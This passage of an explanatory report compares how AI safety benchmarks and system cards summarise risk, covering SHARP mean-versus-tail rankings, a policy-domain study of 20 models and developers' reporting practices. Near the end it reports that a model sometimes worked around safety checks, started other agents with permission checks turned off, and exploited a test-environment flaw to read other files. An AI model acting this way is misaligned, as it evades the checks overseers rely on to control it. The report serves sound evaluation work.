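| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 0.08 | 54% |
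| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 0.27 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 0.39 | 35% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 0.41 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 0.55 | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 0.99 | 22% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 1.06 | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 1.08 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 1.65 | 20% |
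| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 1.83 | 19% |

The mean and the tail average rise together down the table, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a higher tail average. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, is 0.99.

Some agreement between the mean and the tail average is inevitable because the mean includes the worst prompts. But the models rank in the same order when each model's worst 5% of prompts, about 45 results, are left out of its mean. The correlation with the tail average is therefore still 0.99.

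Other choices in the study affect the ranking of models at least as much as the choice between mean and tail. Measuring the worst 10% of prompts instead of the worst 5% also swaps one pair of models. Leaving out either the Claude or the Gemini judge changes the order of three of the 55 pairs.

The claim that models with similar means differ twofold in their tail averages doesn't fit these numbers. Wherever one model's tail average is at least twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as high. Among pairs whose means are within 10% of each other, the tail averages differ by at most 13%. Abhishek and colleagues also write that the mean spans a narrower range than the tail average, which is true in absolute terms but not in relative terms. The highest mean is 14 times the lowest, while the highest tail average is five times the lowest.

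The paper's example of how the choice of measure can change a decision is gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat, but these models rank seventh and eighth on both measures, and their tail averages differ by less than the margin of error. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are a better example because they do swap places, although their 95% intervals also overlap widely (3.15 to 3.83 for Gemini and 3.30 to 4.25 for Claude).

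Abhishek and colleagues recommend that buyers reject every model whose tail average exceeds some limit. On these data, a limit on the mean could select the same models in nearly every case. For example, a tail limit of 4 and a mean limit of 0.6 both accept the first five models in the table. Only a tail limit between 3.50 and 3.78 would select a set of models that no limit on the mean could match.

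### Why the safest model has the most concentrated risk

The worst-5% share tends to be higher for models with lower risk. It is highest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the lowest risk on every measure, and lowest for Llama 3.1 405B, which has the highest. Its Spearman correlation with the tail average is −0.95.

This is possible because a tail share compares the worst prompts with the average, and the average can fall faster than the tail. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average risk is about a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's on each model's worst 5% of prompts, and about a 24th on the other 95%. Claude is much safer on both, but its worst prompts make up a larger share of its smaller total risk.

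A buyer who chose the model with the least concentrated risk would therefore get the model whose worst answers are worse than any other model's. The share of risk that comes from the worst 5% of prompts is more useful to a developer deciding what to repair. Eliminating the risk on those prompts would cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's mean risk by more than half, but Llama 3.1 405B's by only about a fifth.

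The logarithm affects the size of these shares. Raising one of the four scores from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.3 to the log-risk, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.90. A few near-maximal scores can therefore dominate a model's total. The paper also gives means and tail averages on the original 0-to-1 scale, so readers can do the same calculation without the logarithm.

| Worst-5% share of | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 405B |
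|---|---|---|
| Log-risk | 54% | 19% |
| Combined harm score H | 38% | 8% |
| Bias score | 93% | 14% |
| Ethics score | 56% | 14% |
| Fairness score | 42% | 13% |
| Score for unreliable information | 31% | 11% |

The safer model's risk is more concentrated on every scale, but the degree of concentration varies a lot between scales. Almost all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured bias comes from 5% of prompts, while its unreliable answers are much more spread out.

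Part of the contrast on the bounded scales comes from their upper limit. Llama 3.1 405B has a mean H of 0.61. Since no answer can score above 1, the worst 5% of its prompts can account for at most 0.05/0.61, or about 8%, of the total, and they account for almost exactly that much. A high failure rate limits the Gini coefficient of failure probabilities in the same way. The log-risk is much less constrained by an upper limit, so the limit can't explain the whole contrast.

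### Limits of the SHARP test

The worst 5% of 901 prompts is only about 45, so the tail averages are uncertain. The 95% interval for Llama 3.1 405B runs from 6.9 to 10.2. For 11 of the 55 pairs of models, it is unclear from the data which has the higher tail average. Abhishek and colleagues therefore suggest sorting models into tiers instead of ranking them strictly, which seems sensible.

SHARP also collected only one answer per prompt from each model and used the same answers both to select the tail and to measure it, so chance inflates all the tail shares. The inflation is probably largest for the safest models, whose failures are rarest, so it may exaggerate the contrast between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Llama models.

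The scores are ordinal, so they rank answers but do not measure how much worse one is than another. Another equally defensible scale would keep the order of each model's answers but change the means, the tail averages and the shares. The correlation between mean and tail holds up fairly well under such changes. It is between 0.97 and 0.98 for each of the four separate scores. The lowest correlation in the paper's own comparison of measures is 0.92, between the mean of H and the tail average of each answer's highest score among the four.

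The eleven models also amount to fewer than eleven independent tests, because their worst prompts partly overlap and several models come from the same developers. Differences between prompts explain 26% of the variation in log-risk, and differences between models explain 14%. A further analysis found that the worst results cluster moderately on particular prompts. Its estimate implies that a prompt one standard deviation more troublesome than usual has about 1.65 times the usual odds of landing in a given model's worst 5%. Even so, each model has some bad prompts of its own.

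Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models they judged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have favored its own style. A low score can also mean that a model refused to answer rather than answered safely.

The largest limitation is that the tail is defined as the worst 5% of answers, which is not rare, and none of the 901 prompts tests for a catastrophic failure. The results show that a model's ordinary answers are a good guide to this tail in the same test, but not whether they are a guide to the one-in-a-million failures that forecasts beyond the sample are meant to estimate. Less extreme results can also be a poor guide to severe failures that are more common than that. In the radiology benchmark RadSaFE-200, for example, the most severe errors fell outside the questions with the most high-risk errors.

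### What an average over safety domains conceals

Average safety scores can rank models correctly without showing where each one fails. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested 20 commercial models in May and June 2025 on ten written safety policies. A tool made by Contreras's employer, Aymara, wrote 25 adversarial prompts for each policy and scored each answer as safe or unsafe. Contreras removed 24 prompts that the tool had scored inconsistently, leaving 226. A human rater agreed with the tool on 93% of a sample of answers.

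The models gave safe answers 73.2% of the time on average, but this figure describes few of the ten domains.

| Domain | Average safe rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Malicious use | 91.8% | 68.0% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 79.5% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% | 8.7% | 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
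| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | 9.1% | 45.5% |

Safety scores vary much more between domains than between models. Contreras's test statistics imply that differences between domains account for about 64% of the variation in the 200 scores (20 models in ten domains), and differences between models for about 15%. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which domains the tester includes. Replacing the privacy prompts with more misinformation prompts would raise the average from 73% to about 80% without any change in the models.

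Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest overall score, 86.2%, but gave safe answers to only 45.5% of the privacy prompts. If each domain counts equally, privacy accounts for about 40% of its unsafe answers. Command R had the lowest overall score, and its worst domain accounts for only about 19% of its unsafe answers. As in the SHARP data, the safer model's failures are more concentrated, but it still scores higher in its worst domain than the other model does in its own.

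Overall scores also predict worst-domain scores across all 20 models (Spearman correlation of about 0.78), but less closely than means predict tails in SHARP. Grok 3 is the clearest exception. It ranked 13th overall with 68.7%, but its lowest domain score was 40.9%, compared with 31.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, which ranked second overall with 86.0%. Those two low scores come from nine and seven safe answers out of 22, so this reversal could easily be due to chance.

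The low scores on privacy reflect a disagreement about policy as well as a weakness in the models. Contreras counted impersonating a public figure as a violation, but some developers may consider it acceptable satire and may never have trained their models to refuse it. The scores also give every unsafe answer the same weight, so they show that unsafe answers are frequent in this domain but don't measure how severe they are. Even so, a company that wants to build a tool for writing in other people's voices would learn much more from the privacy score than from the overall score.

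### How developers report safety results

AI companies release most major models with a system card, a document that describes the model and the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports several kinds of results.

The main result on harmful requests is an average across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested single requests and counted the share of answers that did not help with the harm. Without any added instructions, Fable 5.1's rate was 94.67%, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The card attributes most of the gap to requests about illegal drugs but doesn't give a rate for that area. If the 16 areas had equal numbers of prompts, drugs would account for more than half of the 1.67-point gap only if Fable 5.1's rate in that area was at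 least 13 points lower than Opus 5's.

Such a drop can look worse than it is. In one case, the model refused to name an injection dose but then gave details on how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly, and counted many answers as harmful because they included details like these, even when they discouraged drug use. Once the category scores have shown where the extra failures are, someone still has to read the examples to judge how serious they are.

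The average also depends on the setting. On claude.ai, where the model receives additional safety instructions, Fable 5.1's harmless rate was 99.53%, compared with 98.54% for Opus 5. The newer model therefore does worse than its predecessor in one setting and better in the other.

For conversations with several turns, the card reports results by category. In child safety, the model without added instructions responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations in which a simulated user tried to steer it. On claude.ai, it behaved appropriately in all of these conversations. Anthropic warns against comparing the conversation scores between categories because each category has its own grading rules. A worst-group score across categories would therefore mean little, since the lowest score might only reflect stricter rules.

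Opposite changes in different categories can cancel out in an average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's overall performance on safety tests as broadly comparable to Opus 5's. But in longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in the biological weapons category and worse in surveillance and covert influence campaigns.

Some of Anthropic's tests already include the repeated runs needed to measure how concentrated failures are. The Fable 5.1 card describes 16 scenarios about influence campaigns, with ten conversations for each, and reports the share of all 160 conversations in which the model behaved appropriately. A pooled rate of 90% could mean one failure in every scenario, or ten in one scenario and six in another. Anthropic also ran a test of resistance to automated attackers eight times per model to narrow the error bars, but a more precise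 average doesn't show whether the same attacks succeed each time.

The cards report extremes mainly as rare-event rates, single incidents and maximum scores. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found that the model sometimes worked around safety checks or started other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still mean almost 100 cases per million. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files elsewhere. Anthropic rated this incident low in severity. Neither result would show up in a harmless rate.

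Incidents of this kind also affect Anthropic's judgment of catastrophic risk. In the same card, Anthropic raises its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

In tests of dangerous abilities, the best result can matter more than the average, because a single workable plan for a weapon would be enough to do harm. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a biology exercise from the November card for the next version of the model, where Anthropic reports that no plan written with the model's help had so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. This result describes the maximum score, and an average would not show whether any one plan had scored higher.

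OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as a good guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with extra computation run in parallel. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter. Relying on GPT-5.5's results may be reasonable for average failure rates, but if the parallel runs work like a majority vote, Pro's failures could be rarer and more concentrated than GPT-5.5's.

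In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Google's card for the older Gemini 3 Pro because it described many tests without giving their results. He found several cases of the same omission in Anthropic's much longer card for Claude Opus 4.5. Without those results, outsiders can't check the average, let alone the tail.
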